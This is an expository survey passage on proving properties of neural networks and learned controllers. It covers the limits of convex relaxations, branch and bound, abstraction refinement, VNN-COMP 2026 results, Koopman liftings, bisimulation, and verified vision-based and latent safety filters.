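Mao and colleagues turned this into a general theorem and formalised it in the proof-checking language Lean. For any input region with flat sides and any error $T$, there is a ReLU network for which even the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation gives a lower bound at least $T$ below the true minimum. Treating several layers together doesn't help in general, because for any fixed share of the layers below 100%, the relaxation that handles that share jointly still gives too low a bound for some network. The proof takes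 a network with a loose layer-by-layer bound and inserts layers that leave their input unchanged between its two halves, until no group of jointly treated layers spans both. A relaxation that handled all layers at once would be exact, but computing it amounts to solving the original problem.

The theorem says that bad networks exist, so one might hope to train networks that avoid the trouble. This is possible only up to a point, and it depends on the relaxation. The maximum of two numbers can be computed as

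$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The maximum of two inputs can be written as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation of this ReLU gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the maximum instead of 1. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs, whatever its weights, gets exact bounds from relaxations that treat each neuron separately. A relaxation that considers the ReLU together with $x_2$ can use the inequality $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$, which gives the correct bound of 1.

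Mao and colleagues show that any ReLU network can be rewritten, without changing its outputs on the given region, so that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. But their rewriting uses the exact bounds, which the verifier was supposed to find.

Box proofs can fail even on very small tasks. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that boxes cannot prove. They prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer: for any radius below 1, there is a set of points at distance 2 from each other that no such network can classify with a box proof of robustness at that radius. The balls of that radius around the points don't overlap, so the task itself is not contradictory.

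*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) shows that for a given function and error δ, one can construct a network that approximates the function and whose box analysis is also accurate to within δ. This is consistent with the negative result from Mirman and colleagues because the choices are made in a different order. Wang fixes the function and the error and then builds a network, while Mirman and colleagues fix the network and then look for a property that boxes can't prove about it. Someone who knows in advance which property matters and how much error is tolerable can try to build a network whose box analysis is accurate enough to prove that property.

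Developers do this in practice by training networks to have tight bounds, but such networks are much less accurate. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe state-of-the-art networks of this kind for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. When the training allowed for pixel changes of up to 8/255, the standard-width network classified 57% of the test photographs correctly, and a verifier could certify 35%. Some of this loss comes from robustness itself, so the verifier's limits don't explain all of it.

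### Splitting into cases

Case splits avoid the convexity problem because a union of convex sets needn't be convex. In the example with the spikes, three cases are enough. If the first ReLU's input is negative or zero, then $u_1 = 0$ and the output is at least 1, whatever $u_2$ is. The same holds if the second ReLU's input is negative or zero. If both inputs are positive, the point lies in the triangle, where the output is $2 - u_1 - u_2$, also at least 1. Each case covers a convex set, so an ordinary linear relaxation can handle it without including (1, 1).

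Working through all four examples by hand gives the following bounds. The zonotopes use the sloped enclosure, and the triangles treat each ReLU separately.

| Quantity to bound | True value | Boxes | One zonotope | Triangles | Separate cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest lead of class B | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Largest max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
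| Smallest output in the spike example | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 1 |

Two or three cases suffice in each row, but larger networks may need far more, so better shapes remain useful even for a verifier that splits. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, branch and bound needs no more cases with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation than with single-neuron relaxations, and on some networks it needs exponentially fewer. But the strong relaxation takes much longer to compute for each case, so the proof may not be faster overall.

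### Refining only where a proof fails

Splitting makes the description of the values finer. Another method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, simplifies the network itself and then restores detail where it matters. Researchers first developed it for checking hardware and software. Suppose we want to prove that the single output of a network $N$ never exceeds $c$.

1. Build a smaller network $\bar N$ whose output is at least as large as that of $N$ on every input.
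2. Ask a verifier whether $\bar N(x) \le c$ for all permitted inputs. If so, the same is true of $N$, and the proof is finished.
3. If not, the verifier returns an input $x_0$ with $\bar N(x_0) > c$. Run the original network on it. If $N(x_0) > c$ too, the property is false.
4. Otherwise $x_0$ is a spurious counterexample, which exists only because of the simplification. Undo a part of the simplification that contributed to the error at $x_0$, and return to step 2.

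The loop has to end, because after enough refinements $\bar N$ has become equivalent to $N$.

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds the smaller network by merging neurons. Merging two arbitrary neurons isn't safe, because raising a neuron's value may raise the output along one path and lower it along another. The method therefore first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value can move the output in only one direction. The enlarged network computes the same function as the original.

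Copies of the same kind in the same layer can then be merged. If the copies push the output up, the merged neuron gets the larger of the two incoming weights on each connection, and its outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. It is at least as active as either neuron it replaces, so merging cannot lower the output. If the copies push the output down, the merged neuron gets the smaller incoming weight instead. Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons per layer. Refining the network means taking an original neuron back out of its group.

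The team tested this on ACAS Xu by running the verifier Marabou with and without merging, with a limit of 20 hours per query. Of 90 queries about safety rules, Marabou solved 58 with merging and 35 without. On the queries it solved both ways, merging cut the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The merged networks used to settle the queries had 385 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the originals, because the copying step before merging had enlarged the networks. They were still much easier to verify, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty.

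In another test, on 900 robustness queries with a 20-hour limit for each, Marabou alone solved 893 and the version with merging solved 805. Merging reduced the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds on the queries that both solved, but it failed to finish dozens of other queries that Marabou alone could solve.

### When refinement leads back to the start

A network with two hidden neurons shows how the method can waste its effort. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, use

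$$N(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

and ask whether the output stays at or below 800 for $x$ between 20 and 21. It does, because the largest output is 714. Merging the neurons takes the larger incoming weight, 10, and adds the outgoing weights, so $\bar N(x) = 7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)$. This gives 1,400 at $x = 20$, where the real network gives 680. The counterexample is spurious, and the only possible refinement is to separate the two neurons again. The verifier then has to check the original network after all, and the time spent on the merged one is lost.

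Cohen and colleagues propose changing the property along with the network. Over this input range, the merged network outputs at least 1,400 and the original at most 714, so the merged output is always at least 686 higher. To prove that the original stays at or below 800, a verifier therefore only has to prove that the merged network stays at or below 800 + 686 = 1,486. This holds because the merged network's maximum is 1,470. On ACAS Xu and digit-recognition queries, the version with adjusted properties finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for merging alone.

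The gain is real, but it probably doesn't come from better proofs about merged networks. In the example, the upper bound of 714 already proves the property because it is below 800. The same holds in general for the method as implemented. Let $u$ be the computed upper bound for the original network and $l$ the lower bound for the merged one. The adjusted limit is $c + l - u$. The merged network never outputs less than $l$, so it can stay within that limit only if $u \le c$, in which case $u$ alone proves the original property. The adjustment may also save time by getting past merged networks that are too coarse.

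Their comparison of bounding methods fits this explanation. The tool finished 397 of about 900 ACAS Xu queries when it computed bounds with boxes, the same number as without any adjustment. It finished 851 with symbolic bounds, which are more precise than boxes and express each neuron in terms of the inputs. DeepPoly is the most precise method, but it finished slightly fewer queries within the time limits, 833, because it takes longer to run.

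### How far leading verifiers get

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verifiers on the same problems and on rented computers of equal cost. The tool α,β-CROWN won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and again in 2026, as Ladner and colleagues report. It computes linear lower and upper bounds for each neuron and combines them with branch and bound on a graphics processor. When a ReLU's input could be either negative or positive, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound. The tool adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to suit the property being checked, so it searches for a good abstraction separately for each query.

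In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much case splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries the same kind of optimised linear bounds, but it never splits cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. It also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not explain the whole difference.

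Participants propose the problems and choose which ones to include, and each problem has a time limit, so the 94% solve rate doesn't measure how much of what people would like to know verifiers can prove. For the CIFAR-10 networks and similar ones trained for verification, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries. On the worst of the six networks, this happened on 14% of the queries.

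Network size also limits what can be verified. The networks entered in 2026 range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but some of the properties for the largest one allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers, the entries closest in design to a language model, have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and their proposers simplified them to make verification feasible. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) says that the best verifiers can check robustness for networks with more than a million neurons, but that anything beyond a few million is still a challenge. In September 2026, members of the team behind the verifier NeuralSAT published *ZonoGPT*, a step towards an abstract domain for GPT-type large language models.

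The soundness theorem applies to the method, but the program that implements it can still have bugs. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. This is one reason some researchers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Most of these tools also ignore rounding. SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the ReLU, computes $x/(|x|+1)$ and never decreases as $x$ grows. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at 15 and about 0.93749994 at a number just above 15. A proof that the mathematical function never decreases would therefore not hold for the program that computes it.

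Describing the network as it runs, with every rounding step, avoids this gap but makes proofs much harder to find. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The correct verdicts were known in advance. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%.

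## How do state variables decide what can be proved about a control system?

A network that controls a system acts repeatedly, and each output helps determine the next input. The ten ACAS Xu rules don't cover a whole encounter, and proving something about every later step requires variables that carry enough information from one step to the next.

The *state* of a system is a set of quantities that, together with any future inputs, suffice to predict how the system will evolve. A pendulum's angle alone is not a state, because a pendulum at that angle may be swinging left or right. The angle and the angular velocity together are a state, and so is any pair of numbers from which one can calculate them. The *closed loop* is the system together with its controller. If the controller π responds to state $x$ with the action $\pi(x)$, the next state is

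$$x' = f(x, \pi(x))$$

Control theory has two standard ways to turn a claim about the whole future into a check of one step. An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is safe forever. To check invariance, it is enough to show that each state in the set leads to a state in the set at the next step. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ assigns a number to each state. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, so for any $c$ the states with $V \le c$ form an invariant set. Invariant sets and Lyapunov functions are both certificates, and whether a simple one exists can depend on the state variables.

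### One rotation, two sets of variables

Suppose each step rotates a point in the plane by 45° around the origin and shrinks its distance from the origin by a factor of 0.9. In ordinary coordinates,

$$x' \approx 0.636\,(x - y), \qquad y' \approx 0.636\,(x + y)$$

Both coordinates start between −1 and 1, and a box analysis bounds them separately. If neither can exceed $b$ in size, $x - y$ can be as large as $2b$, so the new bound is about $1.27b$. After ten steps the bound has grown about 11-fold, even though the point's distance from the origin has fallen to about 35% of its initial value.

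The bound for a single step is exact, since the corner (1, −1) moves to $x' \approx 1.27$. The bounds grow over repeated steps because drawing a new box after each step adds corners that the next rotation moves further out. If a box has widths $w_1$ and $w_2$, the tightest box around its image has width $0.636(w_1 + w_2)$ in both directions, so the sum of the widths grows by 27% and no box of positive size is invariant.

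Now take the radius $r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$ as the variable. The whole analysis is

$$r' = 0.9\,r$$

Every disc around the origin is therefore invariant, and $r$ is a Lyapunov function. (A zonotope, which represents weighted sums exactly, would also avoid the growth.)

One can even keep the boxes by adding two redundant variables, $u = (x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (x-y)/\sqrt2$. The step then becomes

$$x' = 0.9v, \quad y' = 0.9u, \quad u' = 0.9x, \quad v' = -0.9y$$

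Each new value is 0.9 times an old one, apart from a possible change of sign, so a common bound on all four variables shrinks by 10% per step. The points that satisfy this bound form a regular octagon, which a 45° rotation maps onto itself. The extra variables add no information about the point, but they let the analysis use the octagon as its bound.

### Position and velocity

The same difficulty affects most machines that move by applying a force. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) uses the example of an object with position $p$ and velocity $v$, where the controller chooses the acceleration. Suppose we want to keep both $p$ and $v$ between −1 and 1. At $p = 1$ and $v = 1$, the object is at the edge of this box and still moving outwards. No force can stop it instantly, so no controller can make the box invariant.

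With the controller $-2p - 3v$, the variables $q_1 = 2p + v$ and $q_2 = p + v$ change at the rates

$$\dot q_1 = -q_1, \qquad \dot q_2 = -2q_2$$

Each variable decays to zero without affecting the other, so every box around zero in these variables is invariant. In position and velocity, such a box is a slanted parallelogram.

The change of variables still helps when a neural controller makes the closed loop nonlinear. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) adds the change of variables to the network as a linear first layer, so that an ordinary network verifier can bound the controller's output over a box in the new variables. Harapanahalli and Coogan also allow more new variables than state dimensions. In their example, $p$, $v$ and $p + v$ must all stay between −1 and 1. The third condition cuts off the bad corner, because at $p = 1$ the velocity can no longer be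 positive. For each face of the resulting shape, their program checks that the system moves inwards or along the face. The training loss includes a penalty for failing this check, so the network learns to control the system in a way that the program can certify.

They trained a controller for a segway with three state variables and 2% uncertainty in each physical parameter. This took 150 seconds including setup, compared with 2,758 seconds for an earlier method that samples the boundary of the set. But their certified region had only about a hundredth of the volume of the earlier method's region, probably because they fixed its shape in advance. Their method also certified a line of 28 vehicles, with 56 state variables described by 84 bounded quantities, in about 25 minutes.

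### Making a nonlinear system linear

In these examples, the useful variables were easy to find because the systems, apart from the neural controllers, were linear or nearly so. For a linear system, a single matrix describes the effect of any number of steps, and standard software can search for a Lyapunov function. *Koopman lifting*, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, tries to give nonlinear systems the same advantages by adding variables. Take the system

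$$x_1' = a\,x_1, \qquad x_2' = b\,x_2 + c\,x_1^2$$

The square makes it nonlinear. If we treat $z = x_1^2$ as a third variable, its next value is $(a x_1)^2 = a^2 z$, and the system becomes exactly linear:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1' \\ x_2' \\ z' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & b & c \\ 0 & 0 & a^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ z \end{pmatrix}$$

Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, analyse a continuous-time version of this system.

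A proof is now easy to find. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.75$ and $c = 1$, the combination $w = x_2 + 2z$ satisfies $w' = 0.75w$, so $V = |w| + z$ is a Lyapunov function that falls by at least 25% per step. In the original variables, this function is $|x_2 + 2x_1^2| + x_1^2$, which few people would think to try.

Koopman's general result is about functions of the state. For any function $g$, let $\mathcal{K}g$ be the function that gives the value of $g$ one step later:

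$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = g(f(x))$$

The operator $\mathcal{K}$ is always linear, because the next value of a sum of two functions is the sum of their next values. But it acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions. A finite lifting requires a finite list of functions whose next values are all weighted sums of the current values of functions on the list.

### Why exact finite liftings are rare

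For $x' = x^2$, the list of powers never closes, because the next value of $x$ is $x^2$, the next value of $x^2$ is $x^4$, and so on. For positive $x$, $\log x$ is a better choice because it doubles at each step. However, $\log x$ is undefined at $x = 0$, one of the system's two resting points.

Liu, Ozay and Sontag prove in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (2023) that continuous-time systems with several resting points often have this problem. A limit set is what a trajectory approaches in the long run, such as a resting point or a repeating cycle. If all trajectories in a connected region stay bounded, and the region contains more than one limit set but at most countably many, then any continuous finite linear lifting sends all the limit sets to the same place and so does not distinguish them.

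A ball rolling with friction between two valleys shows why. The ball can rest exactly at the top of the ridge, but if it starts slightly to one side, it rolls down into a valley. A continuous lifting maps these two nearby starting points to nearby points in the linear system. If that system's trajectories stay bounded, two that start very close together stay close forever, so the lifted values of the ridge top and the valley bottom must also be close. The second starting point can be as near the ridge top as we like, so the two lifted values must be equal.

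This settled a question on which earlier papers had disagreed. Brunton and colleagues had claimed that a finite linear model can include the original state only if the system has a single isolated resting point. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, disproved this by constructing smooth systems with any finite number of isolated resting points and an exact finite lifting. The theorem of Liu and colleagues does not apply to these systems because some of their trajectories go to infinity, but it does apply to several textbook systems, including the chaotic Lorenz system.

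A learned lifting can satisfy the linear equation perfectly and contain no information, for example by sending every state to the same constant. Liu and colleagues prove that any given continuous lifting that separates two limit sets stops fitting the data perfectly once the samples are dense enough in space and time. A perfect fit over both valleys is therefore a bad sign if the safety property concerns which valley the ball ends up in. One remedy is to learn a separate lifting for each valley.

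Control inputs add another obstacle. Suppose a controller can add an amount $u$ to $x_1$ in the example above, so that $x_1' = a x_1 + u$. The next value of $x_1^2$ is then

$$a^2 x_1^2 + 2a\,x_1 u + u^2$$

which is not linear in $u$. Adding $u$ to $x_2$ instead would cause no such trouble. Shang, Haseli and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems*, prove that this distinction holds in general. An exact linear lifting, even an infinite one, requires that some change of coordinates confine all the nonlinearity to a part of the system that the input never reaches. They give a symbolic procedure for testing this. If a system fails the test, no choice of lifting functions can remove the error, and an engineer has to allow for it.

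### Putting a bound on the error

In practice, people choose or learn a finite list of functions and fit a matrix to data. *DiSKO* (Moustroufis and Tsiotras, 2026) separates two errors in such a model. One comes from having too little data. The other arises because the next values of the functions are not weighted sums of functions on the list, and more data can't remove it. A proof about the fitted matrix can be applied to the real system only after someone has bounded the total error.

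Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, do this with a network verifier. They prove that the model's prediction differs from the true dynamics by at most ε everywhere in a region. While it stays in the region, the real system then behaves like the model with an unknown disturbance of at most ε per step, so any property that holds for all such disturbances also holds for the real system. In the rotation example, an error of at most ε in the predicted point gives

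$$r' \le 0.9\,r + \varepsilon$$

The disc of radius $R$ is still invariant if ε is at most $0.1R$. A good Lyapunov function leaves room for a bad model.

To obtain the bound, the program divides the region into boxes. In each box, it replaces the true dynamics with a linear approximation plus a proven limit on the remainder, and splits the box if the limit is too loose. One test used a learned Koopman model that predicts 50 future states from a starting state. Its mean squared error on held-out data was only 0.002, but the verifier found 29 counterexamples in which the prediction was off by more than the permitted 0.1. The verifier certified 99.03% of the starting region, so the guarantee is unconditional but covers only that part. The method needs reliable bounds on the true dynamics and can be slow. Checking a compressed network against the much larger one it had learned from took 89 hours.

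For systems without known equations, *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee instead. Its method learns a lifting, computes the set of states that the lifted model can reach, and enlarges this set by a margin taken from test runs of the real system. Setting the margin this way is called conformal prediction. Suppose there are 39 test runs and we record the worst prediction error in each. If a new run comes from the same source, each of the 40 runs is equally likely to have the largest error. The new run's error therefore has at most a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding all the others, and a margin equal to the largest recorded error covers it with a probability of at least 97.5%.

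The lifting makes this fast. Simulating 200 time steps with a nonlinear system and a nonlinear controller would require 400 rounds of bounding nonlinear functions, and each round would loosen the result. Because the steps in the lifted space are linear, the verifier has to bound only the network that maps into that space and the one that maps out of it. Nath and colleagues applied the method to simulated robots with up to 28 state variables. But the 97.5% is an average over runs like the test runs, so it does not apply to each starting state separately. It also no longer applies if the robot meets conditions that the test runs did not include.

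### When a smaller system can stand in for the original

The radius is a single number that replaced two coordinates, and the proof about it carried over to the point in the plane. The general condition for this is a *simulation relation*, which pairs states of the original system with states of the reduced one. *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2015) gives a formal definition. In outline, it requires that:

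- Every starting state of the original has a partner among the starting states of the reduced system.
- Partners produce the same output.
- Whenever the original can move to a new state, the reduced system can move to a partner of that state.

The reduced system can then reproduce every sequence of outputs of the original. If the reduced system never produces a bad output, neither does the original. The converse can fail, because the reduced system may also produce outputs that the original can't. Suppose that after each 45° rotation, one coordinate shrinks by 0.9 and the other by 0.5. The radius alone no longer determines the next radius, but a reduced system that allows any new radius between $0.5r$ and $0.9r$ still simulates the original. This is enough to prove that the point never moves farther from the origin. The reduced system also allows the radius to halve at every step, which is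 impossible for the real point because it would have to be on the same axis after every rotation.

If the same pairing also works in the other direction, it is a *bisimulation*, and the two systems match in what can happen as well as in what must happen. In the original rotation example, pairing each point with its radius is a bisimulation as long as the only output is the distance from the origin. If the output includes $x$, the pairing fails, because points with the same radius can have different values of $x$. The radius can therefore be used to check "stays within distance 1" but not "never enters the right half of the plane".

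Exact pairings are rare for physical systems, so engineers also use approximate ones, in which the outputs of paired states differ by at most ε. *Bisimulation functions* measure how far two states are from being bisimilar (*A composition theorem for bisimulation functions*, 2013). To design a controller, engineers need the original system to be able to imitate the reduced one. *Compositional abstraction for networks of control systems* (2016) shows that if a controller keeps the reduced system inside a safe set, some controller keeps the original within ε of that set. If ε is 2 cm, for example, keeping a robot arm at least 10 cm from a wall requires keeping the reduced model at least 12 cm away.

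### What measurements leave out

A proof may be about state variables that the controller can't measure directly. A system is *observable* if its measurements over time, together with the known inputs, determine its state. If two different states would produce the same measurements forever, no calculation from those measurements can distinguish them.

In the rotation example, measuring only $x$ is enough to recover the state, because two successive readings give the other coordinate, $y \approx x - x'/0.636$. If an instrument measures only the radius, no number of readings will recover the angle. Likewise, speed readings alone give the distance a car has driven but not where it started. The same limit applies to neural networks, including those that learn latent states from measurements. A quantity that never affects the measurements can't be recovered from them, so a safety rule about that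 quantity needs another sensor or an assumption about its starting value.

### Turning a network into a table

State variables can also be discrete. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking behaviour trees, which are control programs for robots. At each clock tick, the program runs through a tree of conditions and actions, some of which may use a neural network. The tool passes the program to a model checker, which explores all reachable states of a finite system.

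One example is a drone on a 10×10 grid with 22 obstacles. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons receives four whole numbers, the coordinates of the drone and of its goal, and chooses one of four directions or no move. There are only 10,000 possible inputs, so the tool runs the network on all of them and stores the outputs in a table. The model checker uses this table instead of the neurons, and its verdicts are exact for that network on that grid.

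The model checker proved in about a second that neither of the two networks tested ever flies the drone into an obstacle. It also checked whether the drone always eventually reaches its goal, unless the goal is inside an obstacle. This was true of the network that was right on all of its training data, but false of the one that was right on 99.95%, which could get stuck repeating an action that made no progress. This property can't be written as a rule about single outputs, like the ACAS Xu rules, because it depends on the whole control loop.

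The choice of state variables for the rest of the program also affects how long a check takes. A direct encoding of a behavior tree records which part of the tree is active and the status of every leaf. BehaVerify keeps only the values of the program's variables between ticks, plus any choices made during a tick. Serbinowska and colleagues argue that this encoding is bisimilar to the tick-by-tick definition of the program. On a tree with 263 nodes, it cut the number of possible states from about $2^{227}$ to $2^{10}$ and the time for one check from 53 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

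The size of the table depends on the range of the inputs, not on the size of the network. A 100×100 grid would need 100 million rows. Continuous inputs don't fit in a table, so the tool offers other encodings for them, which the drone experiments did not use. The grid also simplifies how drones move. A real drone can be between two squares, and wind can blow it into the wrong one. The proof applies to real flights only if the grid model simulates them, which someone would have to show separately.

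## When does a guarantee proved on a learned model hold for the real system?

Engineers designed the drone's grid, so they can list how it differs from a real flight. If a neural network has learned the model from data, nobody has such a list, which makes it harder to show that a proof about the model also holds for the real system.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies an aircraft that taxis along a runway in a flight simulator. A network takes a picture from a camera on the wing, shrunk to 8×16 grey pixels, and estimates the crosstrack error $p$ (the distance from the centre line) and the heading error $\theta$ (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway). The formula $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$ turns these estimates into a steering angle. Staying on the runway means $|p| \le 10$ metres, but the network's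 input is 128 pixel values, not $p$, so this is another case of the embedding gap.

The team trained another network to draw the pictures, and put it in the camera's place:

1. They collected 10,000 simulator pictures from a 200-metre stretch of runway, each with its values of $p$ and θ.
2. They trained a generator to draw a picture from $p$, θ and two extra numbers $z$. The extra numbers stand for whatever else changes the view, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.
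3. They trained a small ReLU network to imitate the generator, because most verifiers cannot handle the original design.
4. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
5. They divided the possible values of $p$ and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted $z$.
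6. From these angles and the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach in the next step.

A cell is safe if no chain of such steps starting from it leaves the runway. The controller passed for every starting position on the runway, provided the heading error was reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft started near an edge with its nose pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

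The proof covers every sequence of pictures that the generator can produce for the aircraft's actual $p$ and θ, with $z$ between −0.8 and 0.8. The team originally let $z$ range from −1 to 1 but narrowed the range because the generator often produced flawed pictures near the ends. The proof doesn't cover real pictures that the generator can't produce. Like a specification network, the generator is an unverified network that helps determine what the proven claim means.

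Katz and colleagues measured how much the generator leaves out by using a verifier to find the closest picture it can produce to each training picture. In the worst case, the closest picture showed the runway's edge line at a slightly different angle. A generator trained in another way did much worse because it produced only views between the dashes. This measure helps in choosing a generator, but it doesn't extend the proof to real pictures, because a network's output can change sharply between two almost identical images. The training pictures also came from a single stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work.

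Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, make the missing assumption explicit. For every system state and every condition of the surroundings, the learned model must be able to generate a picture within ε of the real one. Their verifier checks the controller on every picture the model can generate and every picture within ε of one of those, so under this assumption the check covers the real picture.

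The probabilistic part of their guarantee concerns only where the vehicle starts. If the verifier proves safety over a fixed number of steps for $V$ out of $N$ randomly chosen starting states, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability that a new start is safe is at least

$$\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

If all 1,000 starts are verified, this gives 95.7% at 95% confidence. The assumption about ε remains. It concerns every possible picture, so no finite set of photographs can confirm it, but a single photograph could refute it if a search like the one in the taxiing study found no drawable picture within ε of it.

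### Learned states and doomed states

Training such a generator requires pictures labelled with the state. For a robot that handles rope or melts wax, it may not even be clear which quantities make up the state. A *world model* learns a substitute from recorded camera images and actions. Its encoder turns recent images into a vector $z$, the latent state, and a second network $f$ predicts the next latent state $f(z,a)$ after an action $a$. (This $z$ describes the whole situation, unlike the generator's extra inputs.)

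A *latent safety filter* uses these predictions to block dangerous actions. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give negative values to failures. It isn't enough to avoid states that have already failed, so the filter also needs a value function $V$, as Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) explain in *AnySafe*. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, it satisfies

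$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\Big\}$$

If $V(z)$ is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. Take a cart that rolls towards a wall and can reduce its speed by at most 1 metre per step before each move. Let ℓ be its distance from the wall minus half a metre. At a distance of 1 metre and a speed of 2 metres per step, ℓ is 0.5, so the cart has not failed yet. But even with full braking it moves another metre and hits the wall, where ℓ is −0.5, so $V = -0.5$. A cart standing still at the same distance has $V = 0.5$.

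The filter predicts the latent state that a proposed action would lead to. If $V$ at that state is above a threshold, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest $V$. In practice, a network learns to approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning on futures that the world model predicts. The encoder, the predictions, the classifier and $V$ are all learned, so the reliability of a positive $V$ depends on the accuracy of all four.

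The layout of the latent space also matters. Agrawal and colleagues let a user specify what to avoid by showing the robot a picture, and ℓ measures how much the current latent state differs from the picture's. Similarity in the original latent space often didn't match what people meant by a similar failure, so the team trained another map from that space to one where similarity matched better.

### What the camera doesn't show

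If the encoder keeps the cart's distance but not its speed, the moving cart and the stationary one have the same latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested two versions of this problem on a robot arm.

In the first experiment, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. An ordinary camera barely shows the temperature. A filter whose world model received both camera and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter that used only the camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials. A simple classifier on the camera's latent codes was 87% accurate, but most moments in the data are safe, so a classifier can score well while missing many unsafe ones. The team estimated that camera images alone removed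 only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while camera and infrared images together removed 85%.

In the second test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could detect a spill, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

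Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that the filter would let through about 12% of spills. Both filters let through 14%. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of the pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration made the two filters about equally safe, but the camera-only filter refused more harmless pours because it lacked touch information.

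### Wrong predictions

Even when a latent state contains the right quantities, the model can mispredict how they will change. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Existing filters failed to react in time, and the car crashed. One filter looks for disagreement among several prediction networks, but these networks had learned from the same data and made the same wrong prediction. Another checks whether the values $V$ are consistent with each other, but they can be consistent even if the world model behind them is wrong.

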